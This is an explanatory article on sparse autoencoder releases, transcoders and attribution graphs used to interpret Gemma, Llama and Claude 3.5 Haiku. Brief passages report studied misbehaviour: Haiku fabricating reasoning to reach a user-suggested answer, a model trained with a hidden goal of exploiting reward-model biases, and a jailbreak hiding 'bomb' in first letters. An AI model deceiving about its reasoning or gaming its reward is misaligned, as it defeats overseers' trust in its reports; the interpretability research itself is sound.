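*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer of these ten models has SAEs at the same three locations, along with transcoders. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

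For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base-model SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' own answers to prompts from two public datasets. They also changed the training to fix known flaws. One new penalty pushes the number of active features towards a chosen target. Another discourages features that are active too often, and a strong version of it could eliminate features active on more than 10% of tokens. According to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a dictionary reconstruct activations without help from the rest, reduces feature absorption. This is when a general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for cities might not activate on "Paris" because Paris has its own feature.

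The release also contains two kinds of dictionary that span several layers. A crosscoder is trained on several layers at once, so a concept that persists across layers can appear as one feature instead of several near-copies. Each Gemma 3 model has crosscoders covering four layers. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the type Anthropic used for attribution graphs in 2025, are included only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. A CLT connects each layer to every later one, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its parameters.

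In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) hoped outsiders would use the first release to study hallucinations, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The 2025 announcement adds refusals and cases where the written reasoning doesn't match the model's internal state. In it, the team argues that larger models are essential because some behaviours appear only at scale, citing C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter biology model that helped researchers find a possible pathway for cancer therapy. None of the new dictionaries was trained on C2S Scale, and nobody has yet used these tools to explain that behaviour, so the example only illustrates what the team hopes for. By then the team had made basic SAE research a lower priority after its own negative results.

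### Gemma is not Gemini

Some press coverage confused Gemma with Gemini. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* first describes tools for interpreting "Gemini 3 models", although it later refers correctly to Gemma 3. Google's documentation, *Gemma Scope*, lists the first release for Gemma 2 and the second for Gemma 3.

None of these dictionaries works on Gemini, Google's proprietary family. The closest connection is that Lieberum and colleagues took the prompts for their chat experiment from data used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Gemma generated the responses and the activations. The 2024 papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, describe dictionaries trained on Claude and GPT-4.

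### Other public dictionaries

Several other groups have released dictionaries for open models. The table lists the main ones.

| Release | Models | Coverage | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All layers of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | 2024 |
| Llama Scope (Fudan University) | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers | 2024 |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One layer of each | 2025 |
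| Goodfire's R1 SAEs | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | One layer | 2025 |
| Arditi's gpt-oss SAEs | gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream | 2025 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All layers | 2025 |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All layers, residual stream only | 2026 |

Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries with 32,000 or 128,000 features each. Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but covered only layer 50, with an average of 121 active features per token (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, 2025). OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, and an outside researcher, Andy Arditi, trained dictionaries for it with 131,000 features each. These are available through Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page.

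*Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) used OpenAI's TopK design with 50 or 100 active features, along with the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues had introduced for dead features. Almost all of the resulting SAEs had a negligible number of dead features, so this part of the method seems to have carried over well from GPT-4. The paper also gives a single, selected example of a practical use. A Qwen3 model had mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were on that answer and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese.

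Outsiders can't exactly retrain most of these dictionaries because the developers used private text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training data for both Gemma Scope releases and Qwen-Scope as proprietary, while Llama Scope used a public dataset. The paper presents SAEs trained on public text for the chat versions of Qwen3, partly to fill this gap.

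Many of these releases are available on Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin. It also lists newer dictionaries by the researcher David Chanin for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, see the text that activates each one most strongly, and steer some of the models. They can also enter their own sentence and see which features it activates, which Anthropic's published samples for Claude 3 Sonnet don't allow.

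### The largest open model with a dictionary

As of late 2026, the largest open model with public dictionaries appears to be DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and writes out long reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two SAEs, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model of this size, so Goodfire also published databases of the text that most strongly activates each feature. Researchers who can't run R1 can do little more with its dictionaries than readers of the Claude paper can do with Anthropic's samples.

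Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesises that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. When Goodfire increased some features too far, R1 unexpectedly went back to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher settings. Goodfire had not seen either effect in models without this kind of reasoning, but it had not studied them systematically.

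Researchers have trained dictionaries on larger open models but have not always released them. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, but announces no release. Goodfire collected activations from 3 billion tokens at one layer, about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting that much takes about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. One layer of a very large model is therefore within reach of a well-funded company, though covering every layer would multiply both the storage and the training. Open models also keep growing. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is more than four times as many as R1.

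### What outsiders found with the dictionaries

Public weights let other researchers check the dictionaries themselves. One worry is that a dictionary might get a good score by reconstructing a few outlier activations well and the rest badly. These outliers, often at the first token, are far larger than the other activations and can account for much of the total variance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports reconstruction errors on the same Wikipedia text for 44 released SAEs from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 set. For a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 6 of the 2B model, with 38 features active on average, the unexplained variance was 22.6%. It rose only to 23.8% when the measure excluded the outsized component. For a version with 76 active features, it rose from 18.6% to 19.7%. The outliers therefore did not account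 for the scores of these two dictionaries. The paper also covers six Qwen-Scope dictionaries, but Alibaba filtered out very large activations during their training without specifying the exact cutoff, so outsiders can't repeat that step precisely.

The Gemma figures are lower than the figure of up to 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they come from an early layer of a much smaller model and from different text.

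Another study used the releases to question how much SAEs improve on a model's own components. Each neuron in an MLP has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream. Some researchers compare these to a key and a value in a memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these built-in units with dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, including Gemma Scope versions with about 100 active features per token. It concludes that the built-in units are nearly as interpretable as SAE features, which seems to conflict with the Claude 3 Sonnet study, where random SAE features were clearly easier to explain than random neurons. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, so either result could be specific to its setting.

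## How do attribution graphs work, and what did they show in Claude 3.5 Haiku?

An attribution graph maps how a model gets from one concept to the next on a single prompt. A dictionary of features only shows which concepts are present in an activation. The Kobe Bryant test on Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, showed that the Los Angeles and California features both mattered for the answer, but not whether one had activated the other.

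Anthropic introduced its version of attribution graphs in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The core of the method came from 2024 research on small open models.

### Transcoders on GPT-2 and Pythia

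MLPs make it hard to trace links between SAE features. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of an early feature on a later one changes from input to input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that even if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, Polish surnames might not activate it on others, and English surnames might activate it too.

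They got around this with transcoders, which other researchers had proposed but not explored in detail. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the vector x that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out. The loss is the SAE loss with the MLP's output as the target in place of x itself:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + …)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction, and z_1, z_2 and so on are the feature activations.

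When a transcoder replaces each MLP, the direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j at the same token is z_i (d_i · e_j). Here z_i is the earlier feature's activation, d_i is the direction that feature adds to the output (its decoder direction), and e_j is the direction that determines how active the later feature is (its encoder direction). If d_i is (1, 0, 2) and e_j is (0, 1, 0.5), the dot product is 1, so an activation of 3 contributes 3 to the later feature. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt.

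Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, the transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs did. The researchers also rated 50 random features of each kind without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

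In another test, the researchers tried to work out what a GPT-2 feature responded to without reading any text that activated it. They looked only at its connections, which led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it was active on semicolons inside academic citations, and the text that activated it confirmed this.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder of this kind covers one layer, so it is also called a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, with residual stream x^ℓ, the equations are

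a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

The matrix W_enc^ℓ contains the encoder directions of the features at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists their activations, and ŷ^ℓ is that layer's predicted MLP output. Every pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strongly active features.

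CLTs connect layers in this way because models often represent the same thing at several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from PLTs contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to follow, but it can hide real interactions between features. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, which the CLT graph doesn't show.

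Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model that they call 18L. The results for the largest CLT on each model were:

| Measure | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's error is almost twice as high, even though its CLT has more features and more of them are active at once. OpenAI had likewise found that larger models were harder to reconstruct.

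### The replacement model

The replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output and computes attention as usual. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, so errors can build up. With the largest CLT, 18L's replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is not a good basis for explaining a particular answer.

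The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and the CLT's prediction, and add these differences to the CLT's outputs as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the residual stream.

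The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with transcoders, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also not evidence that the features explain anything, since even a useless CLT would match just as well once the error terms supplied everything it failed to reconstruct.

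### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms, and the likely next tokens. An edge from node s to node t shows the direct effect of s on t. For features, its weight is

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the effect that one unit of s has on t through the residual stream and the frozen attention.

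Freezing makes these effects linear, so a feature's value before the JumpReLU threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature might get 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.2. A researcher can then ask what activated the Texas feature, and so on back to the prompt. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so they can't be traced back any further.

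Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their method as essentially the same as in Dunefsky and colleagues' work. Ameisen's group added cross-layer features, error nodes, a different pruning method and an interactive viewer.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. In the invented example, the Texas feature supplies 2.0 out of 3.8, or 53%, of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output "Austin", the path from Texas through "say Austin" has a strength of about 0.26. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, this formula adds up paths of every length at once:

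B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for roughly 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

The researchers then group related features by hand into what they call supernodes. For example, when 18L completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for different contexts or capitalisation. They were grouped because only the word's first letter mattered here. The team tried several automatic grouping methods but found none good enough.

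Grouping is necessary partly because single features are often too specific. When the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", no feature was active on all twelve. But grouping also requires judgement, and another researcher might group the features differently and get a different diagram. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer.

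### How well do the graphs match the model?

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph consists of error nodes, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines plainly. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Completeness gives partial credit, so it is usually higher. In one example graph for 18L, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, meaning that about two-fifths of the influence started at error nodes.

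A graph could score well on both and still be wrong about how the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes in 18L and its local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers, so long chains of features are less trustworthy than short ones.

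To test individual claims, the researchers intervene in the original model. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero often has too little effect. They suspect this happens because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They apply the change up to a chosen layer, typically the one where the effect is largest, and usually keep attention frozen.

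Some of these tests are close to circular. If the graph has a direct edge from A to B, the intervention uses the same weights that produced the edge, so suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. Checking whether the effect continues to C and the model's answer is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the answer as the most important evidence.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

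Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

To build the graph, Lindsey and colleagues first sorted the active features into groups. The "capital" group included four features that were most active on the exact word "capital". Others were more general, such as one that was also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The researchers also found features, labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin", that mainly push the model towards particular next words.

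In the simplified graph, the Dallas features activate a group of Texas features, and the "capital" group activates "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups each raise the score for "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph has a shortcut of direct positive links from the Dallas features to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed groups of features one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

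In the most convincing test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified its California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not produce the new state's capital. Similar swaps worked with other places, though those that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

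The swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes without an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that both routes operate on this prompt.

### Rhyme planning

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

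These features also affected the words in between. They were linked to features for comparisons, which contributed to the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Of the positions they tried, the line break was the only one where changing the planned word had an effect.

They then injected either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Haiku doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the CLT lacked features for some of the planned words.

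### Addition

For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other found the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the usual school method of carrying the 1, which did not appear in the graph.

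Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a citation for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku had to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

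### Circuits shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had a similar structure, with shared features for smallness and opposites and separate features for the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so the circuits overlapped but were not identical.

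The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. For this to work, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation. They could also change "small" to "hot", or change the output language, while leaving the rest of the task intact.

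To see how common such sharing is, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. However, the shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages, which suggests that English is something like a default output language.

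### The "can't answer" circuit

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him, but when they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The graphs suggest that Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt give positive input to a group of "can't answer" features. Features for known people and known answers suppress that group, and Jordan's name activates them while Batkin's doesn't.

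Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, and most of the interventions needed activations far above those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

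The circuit may explain one natural hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because his name was familiar even though the model couldn't identify one of his papers. Strongly suppressing those features made Haiku decline to answer.

### Reasoning, refusals and a hidden goal

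The remaining case studies are closer to practical uses. In one, Haiku had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 as part of a longer problem, which it can't do on its own. The user had suggested a final answer of 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it, while its written reasoning presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. Suppressing the features for 4 moved the model away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggestion changed the answer to match. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, which made this easier than looking for dishonest reasoning without one.

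In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant patient, and Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis in the graph.

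Another study used a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku assembled the letters separately and wrote the word before any features for a dangerous request were strongly active. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point could make it refuse immediately.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a variant of the model that other Anthropic researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal. It tried to get high scores from the automated scoring system used in training by exploiting that system's known biases, such as scoring poems higher when they end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active on all 100 short chat prompts tested, but on only one of the same texts without the chat format. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

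### What the graphs leave out

Attention is the largest gap in attribution graphs. Freezing it lets the researchers follow information from one token to another, but the graph doesn't show why the model moved that information. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but misses the important step, where the model looked for the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Haiku picked 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how it identified the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

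Error nodes can also make up most of a graph. When the researchers scrambled the letters and capitalization in a request for malicious software, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Haiku refused the request, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The text was unlike most of the CLT's training data, so the method may work worst on the unusual inputs that safety researchers particularly care about.

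A standard graph contains only active features, but inactive features can matter just as much. To explain why Haiku answered the Jordan question, the researchers had to compare it with the Batkin question and add the missing "can't answer" features themselves.

Each graph also covers just one prompt. A CLT's weights between features, however, are the same for every prompt, and the researchers used them to link a general "harmful request" feature to features for many specific harms. Most of these weights were hard to interpret. Many large ones connect features that are rarely or never active together, so they have no effect in practice.

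The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They describe the case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on at least some prompts. They suspect that it operates more widely but can't guarantee it.

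## What had to change to build attribution graphs for open models?

Building attribution graphs for an open model first required training transcoders for it. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the kind Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, take a lot of compute to train, so the first public tools used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) instead. Researchers from five organisations later measured how much was lost by using PLTs.

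### The May 2025 release

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that generates attribution graphs for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the company's Fellows programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research built an interface for it on Neuronpedia. At first the library supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

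The release contained nothing that runs on Claude. Neuronpedia displays the Haiku graphs from Anthropic's paper (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*), but visitors can't generate Haiku graphs for their own prompts. They can generate graphs for Gemma 2 2B, and had made almost 5,000 by mid-June.

The library follows Ameisen and colleagues' procedure, including their pruning, and uses their viewer. It selects up to ten of the most likely next tokens and works backwards from them. For each node, one backward pass (the calculation that normally supplies gradients for training) gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on that node. Users can also run interventions on the features they find.

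Little of this depends on which model the user loads. Fitting it onto academic hardware was harder. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the *circuit-tracer* library leaves the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). This lets Gemma 2 2B run on a free online GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. Long prompts remain a problem because every extra token brings more active features, and the table of effects between them grows even faster. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens.

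The library does not train transcoders. Hanna and Piotrowski trained their own for Llama, and for Gemma they used the set that Google DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues had found that, at the same sparsity, those transcoders damaged Gemma's predictions more than SAEs trained on the MLP outputs did, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on GPT-2 and Pythia. Lieberum's team listed several possible reasons for the difference, including that transcoders might not scale to larger or more modern models and that one of the two groups might have made a mistake in its code, but did not determine which was right.

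The features also needed new labels. Neuronpedia's existing method used a language model to describe the text on which a feature was most active. This often failed for features that push the model towards a particular next word, such as the "say Austin" features in the Haiku graphs. One Gemma feature was labelled "citation numbers", although the token after its strongest activation was always an 8. Lin describes a new method that also shows the labelling model the tokens that come next. With this method, the same feature was labelled "say 8".

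### Counting the decoders

The cost of a CLT comes mostly from its decoders. A set of PLTs has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix per layer. A CLT has as many encoders, but it needs a decoder for every link from a layer to itself or a later one. For a model with L layers, that makes

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

decoders.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a CLT for it needs 12 decoders for the features at the first layer, 11 for those at the second, and so on, for a total of 78. With the 12 encoders, this makes 90 matrices, compared with 24 for a set of PLTs. Each matrix has 768 parameters per feature, because the model's width is 768. A set of PLTs with 131,072 features per layer therefore has about 2.4 billion parameters, and a CLT of about the same size has only 32,768 features per layer. Either one is nearly 20 times as large as GPT-2 small.

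The difference grows with depth. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so it needs 26 decoders for PLTs and 351 for a CLT. Hanna and colleagues later trained two CLTs for it, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features in total. The smaller CLT's decoders alone contain about 13 billion parameters, five times as many as the model has, and the larger one's contain nearly 80 billion.

Researchers can train PLTs one layer at a time, but they have to train all the layers of a CLT together. The usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. In the August 2025 study by the five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues found that they could store the parameters in 16 bits, but that training became unstable unless each average had 32. That comes to ten bytes per parameter, or over 800 gigabytes for the larger Gemma CLT, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. They also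 mention ways to save memory, such as dropping one of the averages, which they were still testing.

### Training without a data centre

Storing activations is another obstacle. Transcoder training usually mixes tokens from many texts so that a batch doesn't come mostly from one passage, and the easiest way to do this is to save all the activations first and then shuffle them. In Llama 3.2 1B, each token produces an MLP input and an MLP output at each of 16 layers, and each is a vector of 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 131 kilobytes per token, so one billion tokens take more than 130 terabytes, the figure Lindsey and colleagues give. Google DeepMind had stored far more than that for Gemma Scope, but few university groups could store that much.

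Most researchers keep a smaller buffer of a million tokens or more and refill it as training uses them up. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, dropped the buffer in its clt-training library, which runs the language model during training and uses each layer's activations as soon as they are available. This rules out shuffling. Lindsey and colleagues report that training was less stable without shuffling, but that it made little difference to the finished transcoders.

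Splitting a CLT across several GPUs creates a communication problem, because each GPU has to combine its results with the others'. EleutherAI reduced the traffic by sending only the values of the active features, typically a small fraction of the total. The group had also written Attribute, a library for generating attribution graphs, independently of circuit-tracer. It supported CLTs, while the first version of circuit-tracer used only PLTs. In 2026 Draye, Harrasse and colleagues released *CLT-Forge*, another library for training CLTs and building graphs.

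### How much worse are per-layer transcoders?

The August 2025 study compared transcoder designs on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that four teams split the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder. On GPT-2, they trained each kind on 100 million tokens and calculated replacement scores on 260 prompts. GPT-2 has unusually large activations at the first token, which would have distorted the scores, so the researchers added an extra token to the start of every prompt and left it out of the graph.

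CLTs got higher replacement scores than PLTs of the same size on both GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, but the gap was modest. Lindsey and colleagues say that PLTs were "not dramatically worse", which is reassuring for anyone using the early Gemma graphs. However, the two models tested have only 12 and 16 layers. CLTs help by merging features that repeat from layer to layer, and a deeper model may have more of these, so the gap could be wider in a model the size of Haiku.

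The choice of activation function mattered less. JumpReLU worked best for CLTs, but it needed careful tuning, and bad settings left many features dead. For PLTs, TopK worked about as well as JumpReLU and needed less tuning, but it also produced many dead features unless the team added a loss term to prevent this. Lindsey and colleagues warn that one such term, which Ameisen's group had used for Haiku, can keep features alive without making them useful, so having few dead features isn't always a good sign.

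The team also tried to get some of the benefits of a CLT with less compute by adding skip connections to PLTs. A skip connection multiplies the MLP's input by a matrix and adds the result to the sparse features' prediction of the output, which handles the simplest part of what the MLP does. PLTs with skip connections reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but on GPT-2 their replacement scores were generally no better than those of PLTs without them. The researchers suspect that the skip connection also carries errors forward from earlier layers, so more of the influence in the graph traces back to error nodes. On Llama, skip connections gave a small overall advantage, but less than a CLT did.

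Another design, the incremental CLT, reduces the number of decoders by having features share them. It performed about as well as PLTs of the same size. With a skip connection, it came close to a full CLT, a result the researchers were still investigating.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) further improved how TopK divides features between layers. The usual version allows the same number at every layer, but Google DeepMind's researchers had noticed that when the number could vary, their transcoders used more features in later layers, until a sharp drop near the end. The new version ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the most active ones. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 compared with a fixed number per layer, averaged over 100 prompts. The completeness score rose by only 0.008.

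### Sparsity, pruning and a disputed score

A graph with too many features is unreadable. Researchers can reduce the number by training sparser transcoders or by pruning the graph afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for the same final number of features, using either method alone gave worse replacement scores than combining them. They recommend training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the finished graph should have, so 50 to 100 per token for a graph with about 10 per token after pruning.

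Fine-tuning gave the researchers their least expected result. A transcoder is normally trained to copy one MLP's output, without checking whether the whole model still makes the right predictions. The researchers therefore replaced every MLP in GPT-2 at once, left out the error terms, and trained the transcoders to bring the predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. But the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705, and the researchers abandoned the idea. They acknowledge that different training settings might have worked better.

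Whether the lower replacement score was a failure depends on what the replacement model is for. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups the replacement score with reconstruction error and argues that researchers should care more about how closely the full replacement model matches the original. Only a model that behaves like the original without error terms can fully explain the original's behaviour, and changes to it should have the same effects as changes to the original. The fine-tuned transcoders were better by that standard. In a single graph, though, the lower score means that slightly more of the answer comes from nodes nobody can interpret. The drop was under two percentage points, so the fine-tuned version may have been worth keeping for some purposes.

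### Adding attention

Like the Haiku graphs, all of these graphs leave attention unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the restriction to MLPs as a limitation of CLT graphs.

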